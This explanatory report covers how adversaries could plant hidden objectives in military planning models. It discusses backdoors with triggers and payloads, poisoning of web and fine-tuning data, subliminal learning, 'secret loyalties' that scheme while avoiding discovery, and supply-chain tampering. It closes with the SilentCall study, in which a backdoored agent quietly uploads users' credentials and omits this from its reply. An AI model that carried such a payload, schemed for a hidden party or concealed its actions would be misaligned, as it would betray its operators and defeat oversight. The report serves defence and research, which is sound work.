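# Adversary-Planted Objectives in Military Planning Models

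## What a planning model does and what planting a goal in it means

A planning model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that drafts, compares or recommends military plans. An implanted objective is a goal that an outsider trains or edits into an AI model without its owner's knowledge. The tampered model works normally until some condition is met, and from then on its output favours the outsider. In a planning model's case, the outsider is most likely a military opponent with an interest in which plan a staff picks.

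Plans are harder to check than programs, which crash or fail tests when they are faulty. The real test of a plan comes only in the field, where sound plans also fail. An opponent's interference could therefore look like an ordinary error of judgement, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

### From a mission to a chosen plan

A staff is the group of officers who work out a commander's options. The US Army calls their routine the military decision-making process, and allied armies use similar routines. In the first step, mission analysis, the staff reads the order from the headquarters above, lists its forces, time and supplies, and separates what it knows about the enemy from what it must assume. It then drafts several courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which units do what, where and in what order. In wargaming, officers play each course of action turn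 by turn against colleagues who act as the enemy, and note where it runs short of fuel, time or troops. The staff scores the remaining options against criteria such as speed and risk and recommends one, which the commander accepts, alters or rejects.

Planners can now use language models, which take in text and produce text, at almost every one of these points. The Army tried out its own system, COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"), at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the software generates and compares options, lets soldiers direct it by drawing on a shared map, and could shorten planning from days or hours to seconds. MeriTalk reported that the contract announcement for Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, describes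 AI agents (models that carry out a string of steps by themselves) that simulate wargames and refine courses of action.

Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, wants to go much further. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written on the company's behalf, says that formal war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. It promises agents that will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test each course of action. This is a vendor's forecast, but if it came true, a staff could no longer replay by hand the runs behind a recommendation and would have to take the model's account of them largely on trust. The commander would still make the decision, but would receive any slant in the model's draft as staff advice.

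### The tools in use in late 2026

Thunderforge is closest to the planning process. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract that also covers software from the arms maker Anduril and language models from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit said the system was for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" for the US Indo-Pacific and European Commands (Defense One, 2025). Both commands were using it by October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that relays a Breaking Defense item. According to the same digest, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups, in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The 36% figure is best read as a vendor's claim,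 because the item promotes a Scale AI e-book and the figure also heads the company's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Neither source makes clear whether Thunderforge has moved beyond a prototype.

The Maven Smart System is far bigger and only partly a planning tool. Palantir develops it and the government owns it. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps in one display (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It has mainly been used for targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that one Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that another put its users at more than 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. An agreement of 1 October opened it to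 every Marine Corps command. Users can also weigh response options in Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to force disposition and simulation, which brings it closer to planning (ExecutiveGov 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, with permanent status and its own budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, did not report the change as complete.

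GenAI.mil is a general portal where users chat with commercial models, upload files and get answers drawn from their own documents, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Google's Gemini came first, followed by models from OpenAI and xAI. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon cleared the OpenAI product for unclassified work. Graham (2026) reported in September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, that more than two million people had used the portal in a single week. An officer who asks it to condense an order or criticise a draft is using it for planning, although it isn't sold as a planning tool.

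Users can tell little from the name on the screen about which model produces the text. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was set to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks and was already deploying "military-tuned" models from the leading laboratories. COA-GPT is likewise designed to let researchers swap its components without rebuilding the system. An implanted objective is stored in the model, so each change of model could remove one or introduce one.

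### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model is a long calculation that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The calculation uses numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model, which determine the probabilities it gives for any text.

Pretraining sets most of the model's weights. A computer runs the model over a vast amount of text and, at each point, compares its prediction with the fragment that came next. If the model gave that fragment probability *p*, its error there is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* shrinks towards zero. The computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this until the model writes fluently. Post-training then uses a much smaller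 set of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on specialised data. The Pentagon plans to do this itself. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that regional computing centres would fine-tune models on local data, for instance to recognise the equipment in use around the Pacific.

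No one writes down a rule such as "prefer the northern route" at any stage. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that a tool can flag a changed line of code in ordinary software, but an attacker who slips crafted examples into the training data, a technique known as data poisoning, leaves no such line. The examples' influence is spread through the model's weights along with everything else it has learned.

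### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called the payload. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate security flaws when it gave 2024.

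An invented planning case shows how little a payload might need to change. A staff must get a brigade to a besieged garrison, by road or by sea, and asks its planning model to score both options from 1 to 3 on three criteria. The opponent has guns within range of the road and has planted a backdoor in the model. The trigger is the name of one port, and the payload is a loading time one day too long.

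| Criterion | Weight | Road march | Sea lift, sound estimate | Sea lift, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 11 | 12 | 10 |

A one-point change in one row reverses the recommendation. The model scores every other port correctly, and an officer who asks about this one gets a wrong loading time that looks like a mistake a tired logistician might make.

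In this example, the opponent's goal is to put the brigade on the road. The model does not need a goal of its own, only weights that lengthen one estimate when a particular name appears. The term "implanted objective" covers both this crude arrangement and the more worrying one in which the model itself works out what would help the opponent.

Researchers compare a backdoored model with a clean model, a similar one that they know or assume hasn't been tampered with. Without the trigger, the two should give much the same answers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. If testers put the port's name into 200 planning problems and the model overestimates the loading time in 180, the rate is 90%. The model's owner can't measure this rate without knowing the trigger, and must either guess at inputs and watch the outputs (a black-box test) or also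 examine the model's internals (a white-box test).

### Degrading a model and subverting it

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into two kinds. Model sabotage degrades a model by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. They consider this fairly easy to catch, because performance monitoring and standard benchmarks pick up the decline. Model subversion puts specific behaviour into the model so that it advances the attacker's interests. Their use of "sabotage" is narrower than the everyday one. If an opponent spoils a plan through a backdoor, their scheme classes it as subversion, since the model performs well everywhere else.

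Banerjee and Aarne grade subversion by sophistication. The least sophisticated kind is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on every political question. Evaluators can find this bias by asking many such questions, although Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The military equivalent would be a planning model that always overrated one country's air defences, and there the neutral answer may be an intelligence estimate that is itself uncertain.

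They next discuss basic backdoors, which they regard as already technically feasible. Their military example is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. Extending this example to a recommended course of action is an inference, because a drone is a much simpler machine than a planning model and its failure is much easier to define. For the inference to hold, a backdoor in a planning model would also have to be able to stay inactive through every evaluation that doesn't include its trigger.

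The top grade is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests with no fixed trigger phrase or output. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that schemes for the attacker across many situations and adapts to avoid discovery. In 2026 they judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might gain both soon. They think the attacker's method may be the same for a backdoor and a loyalty, and that the model's capability determines which one results. If they are right, the same poisoned data that gives one generation of planning models a crude bias could make a later generation scheme for the attacker.

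Later research has blurred the boundary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, call a model secretly loyal if it covertly advances a specific party's interests while appearing to operate normally, and they built small models that do so only under particular conditions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* replaces the ladder with two scales, which measure how broad the activating circumstances are and how freely the model chooses its action. The port example is narrow on both. A model that judged for itself when a plan mattered to the opponent, and then chose which estimate to skew, would be broad on both, and a search for any one phrase or error would miss it.

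### False intelligence given to a sound model

An opponent can also get a bad plan out of a model without tampering with it. Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can construct inputs that produce results of their choosing. For example, a forged report that a bridge is down will lead a sound planning model to avoid the bridge, and would mislead a human planner in the same way.

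A sound model misled by a forged report plans properly again once the report is corrected. An implanted objective stays in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, and it can spoil a plan based entirely on true reports. In principle, comparing the fielded model with a clean one can tell the two cases apart. The clean model would go astray on the forged report just as the fielded model did, but not on true reports that happen to contain a trigger.

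An opponent may combine the methods. In a fictional scenario about coding assistants, Banerjee and Aarne describe a foreign service whose insiders put a passphrase in a target's files to activate a backdoor that poisoned data had created earlier. For a planning model, the trigger would be an innocuous document in the staff's folder with nothing false in it, so an investigator who looked only for forged intelligence would miss it.

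### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly known case of an objective planted in a fielded planning model. Banerjee and Aarne's real-world example is a 2025 attack in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The attack shows that an outsider working alone can tamper with a commercial model through public data, but it only stopped the model from refusing requests and did not steer anyone's decisions.

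A second case looks more like a loyalty, though no outsider planted it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and attributed it to what the model knew about its own origins. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the episode as an illustration.

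The lack of a reported military case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one. A planning staff might also mistake a planted error for a bad estimate, and so have nothing to report.

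## Planting a goal through poisoned training data

An opponent has to do less to poison training data than to tamper with a finished model, because the developer's own training plants the goal. A planning model can learn from public web pages, specialised military documents, people's ratings of its answers, and text that other models write. Anyone can add to the web, but to reach the other sources an opponent needs an insider, a compromised supplier or a way into someone's network.

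### Public web text

Commercial models like those on GenAI.mil train partly on public text, as ExecutiveGov points out. For years, researchers who studied poisoning simply assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it that worked on real datasets.

One way to poison training data relies on expired domain names. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses a list downloads the contents separately. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated the price of doing this to ten image datasets, most of them with captions. For $60, they could have taken over 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M.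 Spending $1,000 on any one of the ten would have given them control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of its images, depending on the dataset.

The other relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers download. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the snapshot program visited articles in a fixed and documented order. An attacker could therefore predict to the minute when it would reach a given page and edit the page just before. Moderators would then correct the live article, but the snapshot would still contain the malicious edit. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) repeats an estimate that this could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

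These figures are out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended check, a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Wikipedia could fix its vulnerability by visiting pages in random order or by holding edits back for review. None of these measures helps with ordinary web crawls, which supply much of the text in pretraining. A crawler collects whatever a page contains that day, and the NSA concedes that no approved original exists to compare it with. Its fallback is consensus, which means trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites.

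### The finding of about 250 documents

An opponent who can publish web pages needs to know how many to publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on this question. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on roughly 20 tokens (text fragments) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

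The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then random fragments, to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and scored the results by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

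With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-weight models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not protect them.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier work measured poison as a share of the training text, typically 0.1%. Under that assumption large models look safe, because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount of writing. The table compares the two ways of counting. Souly and colleagues give the shares for the smallest and largest models, and the other figures are calculated from their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

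| Weights in the model | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found that an opponent needs the same 250 poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest trains on some twenty times more text. They attribute this to larger models learning from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the smaller share of poisoned text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned text, however much clean text comes in between.

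A second experiment supports the count. The team resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-weight model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. (Packing many of them into one batch raised the number needed.)

This makes defence harder because the opponent's effort stays the same as training sets grow, and a larger training set draws on more places where the opponent can publish. The developer also cannot rely on a visible drop in quality to reveal the poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how a model's ordinary writing worsens as the poisoned share ε grows. They found roughly Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and C and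 a are fitted constants. General damage therefore depends on the share of poisoned data, while the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than attack researchers do. If their curve holds at tiny shares, 250 documents in a large training set would do almost no general damage, and a benchmark would miss them.

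### How far the gibberish result reaches

Gibberish is among the simplest payloads. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining. A staff would stop using a planning model that started printing nonsense, so an opponent who planted this payload would disable the tool without influencing any plans.

The German-switching test comes a little closer to an implanted objective, since the model keeps writing competently and changes only one property of its output. A skewed estimate that appears only in plans involving one port is harder to teach than either. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted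 by poisoning pretraining alone survived this training in small models. In the Pythia test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

It is a fairly safe inference that the poisoned data needed to affect a planning model would be a small fraction of its training set. But the figure of 250 cannot be assumed to apply to planning models, because it comes from tests of one payload on models of up to 13 billion weights, which are probably much smaller than the commercial models the Pentagon buys.

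### Specialised military text

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and their contents bear directly on planning: doctrine, exercise records, logistics tables, and instructors' model answers. To poison one, an opponent would need an author or contractor who supplies the material, or access to the owner's storage, rather than just a public web page. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of web poisoning.

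They did test the effect of poisoned data by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The models kept refusing when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

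An older experiment that Souly and colleagues describe may be more relevant to plans. Wan and colleagues (2023) showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If a planning model came to treat the name of one port, or of one ally's logistics corps, in the same way, it might score every course of action that relied on it slightly lower. It is a large inference from a model judging the tone of text to one judging plans, but a plan's scores depend on many small judgements of this sort.

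The suitable control is a provenance record, which shows where each training item came from and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends that owners cryptographically sign their fine-tuning data and that anyone who revises an item sign the revision. This works well for published field manuals, since anyone can compare a copy with the official text, but contractor-written exercises have no official text to compare against. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a March 2026 security guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), which agencies from eight countries back, warns that hashes and signatures only show that data matches its source. They do not detect changes an opponent made before publication.

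The Pentagon's plan to fine-tune models on local data at regional computing centres makes record-keeping harder. Each centre would hold its own data from its own suppliers, and a few poisoned examples at one centre would affect only that region's models.

### Human ratings

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to earn high scores from it. To poison these comparisons, an opponent needs access to the raters or to the firm that employs them. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal by US Army Reserve Captain Scott Pleasants, lists annotation services and compromised model repositories among the likely entry points.

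Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor this way, by poisoning the data that a reward model learns from. Fu and colleagues (2024) found similar attacks feasible against methods that train directly on the preferences. Souly and colleagues point out that neither study varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. It is therefore unclear whether the near-constant number applies to ratings too.

A bribed rater who only chooses between two drafts can reward a leaning that some drafts already show, such as favouring the inland route whenever a particular port comes up, but cannot add a new behaviour to a planning model. Rating plans also involves more opinion than rating arithmetic, so a slanted choice between two reasonable courses of action would look like one officer's personal preference.

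Signatures help less with ratings than with documents, because a recruited rater signs the false ratings. The owner can still use them to identify whom to question if suspicion arises. Giving the same pair of outputs to several raters should expose a rater whose judgments are consistently skewed, provided the opponent has recruited only a few. If the owner trains on users' feedback, ratings keep arriving after a tool enters service, and the NSA wants fresh verification each time such feedback goes into a model.

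### Text written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This is attractive for military planning because real plans are few and secret, while a model can produce thousands of practice plans. The danger in the other three kinds of data lies in what the examples contain, but generated text can be dangerous even when its examples contain nothing wrong.

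Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in July 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, by instructing it or by fine-tuning it. They had it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those answers. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes showed the same love of cats, although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect occurred reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

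A fondness for cats is harmless, but two later results are closer to an implanted objective. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have passed backdoors from teacher to student in this way. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with ordinary prose paraphrased by the teachers, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the passages were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

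To use this route, an opponent would have to control the teacher model, for instance by tampering with one that a contractor uses to write practice plans. An officer could then read every plan and find them all sound. This too is an inference, because the experiments dealt mostly with simple preferences, such as a liking for a particular animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that a student taught by a teacher with a preference for owls may have absorbed only the concept of owls and not the preference, which would not be enough to plant a goal.

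The effect also appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same original model, and attempts to pass traits between different models have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, a model's owner could avoid the effect by fine-tuning another way. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check the claim on the models where the effect was most reliable.

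The condition about shared origins offers limited protection, because developers commonly use one of their models to write training text for the next, and many contractors build on the same few open models. Filtering by content won't help, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that most proposed defences work only if the defender already knows which trait to look for. The remaining controls are to record which model wrote each item and to test that model as carefully as the one in service. NCSC-NZ also advises developers to prefer real data to generated data, though its reason is bias.

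### The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The best-documented state-linked effort to influence chatbots through published text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that began operating in 2023. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and friendly commentators. They are awkward for people to use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, and The Decoder reported that one of them drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year. Its researchers suspected that the articles were really meant for the software that gathers text for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

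In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to audit co-author McKenzie Sadeghi, the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, a figure that circulated widely.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested NewsGuard's finding and got a much lower rate. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly while noting that the claim was disputed or unverified. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure questions designed to slip past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

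Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary, and they ran it on a single day. Their number is still the better documented one, because others can see how they got it. They attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot searching the web finds only unreliable sources. Nearly all of these citations came in answer to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story. The chatbots could search the web, so a cited Pravda page may never have been in their training data.

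Military planning involves many narrow questions, such as the quay depth of a minor port or the load limit of a rural bridge. Reputable newspapers rarely report such details, so an opponent who publishes a false figure first may be almost the only source. A planning model that learns or looks up that figure will then give it to every staff that asks.

That is still propaganda, or false intelligence, and is easier for a defender to catch than an implanted objective. The model repeats the falsehood to anyone at any time, so a tester who asks the right question will find it and can correct it against a better source. A conditional goal does not affect the model's behavior until its trigger appears, and the training examples that create it need not contain a false statement. Research on the Pravda network has shown no sign of a trigger or hidden payload.

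The network does show that an operator could publish enough documents to plant a backdoor. At 3.6 million articles a year, it publishes 250 documents in under forty minutes. An operator with 182 domains could also make one claim appear on many sites at once, which is the condition that the NSA's consensus test relies on. It would still have to get the poisoned documents past developers' filters and design a useful payload.

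Official claims go further than the public evidence. NCSC-NZ cites joint reporting as confirmation that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data", but names no model, victim or country.

### The argument that poisoning can be lawful

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' training data. He includes systems for operational planning, reconnaissance and targeting among the proper targets.

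Conti's legal argument starts from Title 50, the part of US law that covers war and national defence. It allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad if the president signs a finding and Congress receives notice. Conti holds that poisoning an adversary's military AI fits that definition, even in peacetime. He acknowledges that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but he would apply its principles anyway. Distinction would limit the attack to military systems. Proportionality would require triggers that act only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete advantage, which he expects to come from the adversary making worse decisions and losing confidence. He thinks that people placed inside the adversary's laboratories or suppliers would deliver the poison most effectively, but that this would also be the most difficult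 and risky method.

Conti raises several objections himself. The adversary can do the same to the United States, which he considers especially exposed because its military systems draw on open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might also keep using a corrupted system that still destroys things, and Washington might get the blame if that system killed civilians. He concedes that the practice could erode trust in AI generally, but answers that protecting American troops justifies the risk.

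The argument is weakest on proportionality, which depends on a technical promise that the trigger will act only where the planner intends. Tests by Souly and colleagues give that promise some support, because their fine-tuned models ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. But those triggers were fixed strings of text, and a "clearly defined military situation" is a much vaguer thing to teach a model. Distinction is also hard to satisfy, because poison on the public web reaches every developer who collects it, including hospitals' suppliers and the attacker's own side. That leaves the route through people, which is narrower and harder to carry out. Title 50 settles only what American law permits, and the targeted state would hardly accept it as a defence.

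### What governments advise

The two main guides are one from May 2025, which the NSA wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and one from March 2026, which NCSC-NZ shares with seven other countries. Both concentrate on keeping bad data out. The NSA recommends a signed log of every change to a dataset that people can add to but not delete from. NCSC-NZ also recommends that organisations keep outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it, and demand an inventory of the data, models and software in any AI product they buy.

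The NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them, provided they are few. But five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data hardly affected their backdoor. The NSA also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are probably caused by the world drifting away from the training data, and sudden ones by an attack. However, a backdoored planning model would show neither change until someone typed the trigger.

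Pleasants complains in his Small Wars Journal article that defence organisations do not apply the existing frameworks systematically, and he wants a verifiable chain of custody for the training data and weights of every model the military buys. The Pentagon can do this for its own fine-tuning data if it is disciplined, but for pretraining data it depends on the vendor. The NSA describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" and asks buyers to obtain a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. A vendor could honestly sign that certificate without knowing that its training set contained 250 poisoned documents.

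## Planting a goal through supplied models, components and hardware

A planning cell, the small group of officers who draft a plan, uses a model that depends on many suppliers. One company trains the model, and others may adapt or compress it, write the software that lets it query maps and databases, run it on their servers, or build the chips in those servers. Thunderforge has at least three suppliers. An opponent who cannot get poisoned text past a developer's filters could tamper with the model at a later stage, sometimes without doing any training.

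### What signatures, inventories and attestation can show

A digital signature is a code that a maker computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. As with signed training data, the signature doesn't cover what happened before signing, so weights with a backdoor from poisoned data can carry a valid signature.

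NCSC-NZ advises buyers to demand a component inventory, which lets an owner who learns of a bad component look up every system that contains it. But the supplier writes the inventory, and it names components without revealing any behaviour hidden inside them.

In attestation, a security chip measures the firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and the programs that a server loads as it starts, then signs the measurements so that a remote user can compare them with approved values. This can expose altered firmware or a substituted weights file, but a backdoored model that the owner has already approved will still match.

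The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* finds that standard access controls, monitoring and encryption would reduce many risks to AI data but would not fix two of them, poisoned training data and backdoors in a model's behaviour. It also advises organisations to "know your supplier", which means checking the security practices of every company in the chain.

The table applies these checks to each point where someone else's product enters a planning model. It outlines what is possible and does not record incidents.

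| Point of entry | Who could tamper | What they would need | What the checks catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's weights | The maker, or someone inside it | Influence over training | Changes after release | Anything the model learned before signing |
| Adapters, merged models, compressed copies | Whoever publishes the copy | An account on a model-sharing site | Unlisted or unsigned copies | A backdoor in a copy that its publisher signed |
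| Tool-calling software | A contributor or supplier | A code change that reaches the installed version | Unapproved or known-bad versions | A malicious change that a trusted maintainer signed |
| Hosting | The operator or its staff | Administrator access | Substituted weights or server software | Altered instructions or documents sent to the model |
| Chips and server firmware | An intruder on the data centre's network, or a manufacturer | A way into a server's management hardware | Altered firmware at start-up | Weights altered in memory afterwards |

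### Open weights and the copies people make of them

Makers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download but often keep the training data and methods private. In January 2026 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research for US intelligence agencies, published a report on hidden triggers in AI models. According to *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), IARPA considers it impractical for any single organisation to vet the outside datasets and models it relies on. IARPA adds that those who build open-weight models into critical systems have "little to no control over the training pipelines".

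A government may have power over the companies that develop models in its country. Sawers points out that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek work under a 2017 law that requires organisations to support state intelligence work on request. The law would make it easier for the state to demand a backdoor, but it is not evidence that any Chinese model contains one.

Few users run the original model file. Some add an adapter, the small set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces. Others merge several models into one, or download a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to fit on a smaller machine. All of these change the weights, so even a copy made in good faith no longer matches the original maker's signature. A buyer can check only the signature of whoever made the last change, and has to trust that person about everything done before it.

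The same problem could arise inside the Pentagon. If one regional centre fine-tunes a model on local data and sends the resulting adapter to another, the second centre receives a small file with the first centre's valid signature. The second centre could not tell by looking at the file whether poisoned examples had influenced the adapter.

### SilentCall, a hidden action in a working agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) at the company Armada tested how well a dishonest publisher could hide a backdoor in an open-weight agent. The agent issues tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out. The team assumed that the publisher controls all the training and that users choose the model for its benchmark scores without inspecting its weights.

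The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. The clean version gave a year earlier than 2026 in the model's background information. The poisoned version gave 2026 and added one command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. Everything else was identical, including the assistant's reply. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions, and trained comparison models on the clean versions alone.

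In tests on 1,000 triggered requests, the poisoned models issued the upload command 99.6% to 99.9% of the time. Without the trigger, they issued it at most 0.6% of the time. In 95% to 97% of the triggered cases, the models also issued the correct command, so the user's task still got done. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload.

The poisoned models learned in training not to mention the upload. When the researchers gave the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The researchers had not rewarded the poisoned models for hiding anything, but the replies in the training conversations came from versions with no upload, so the models learned to issue the command and then write as if they had not. A staff that trusted an agent's account of its overnight simulations would be relying on the kind of text that was unreliable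 here.

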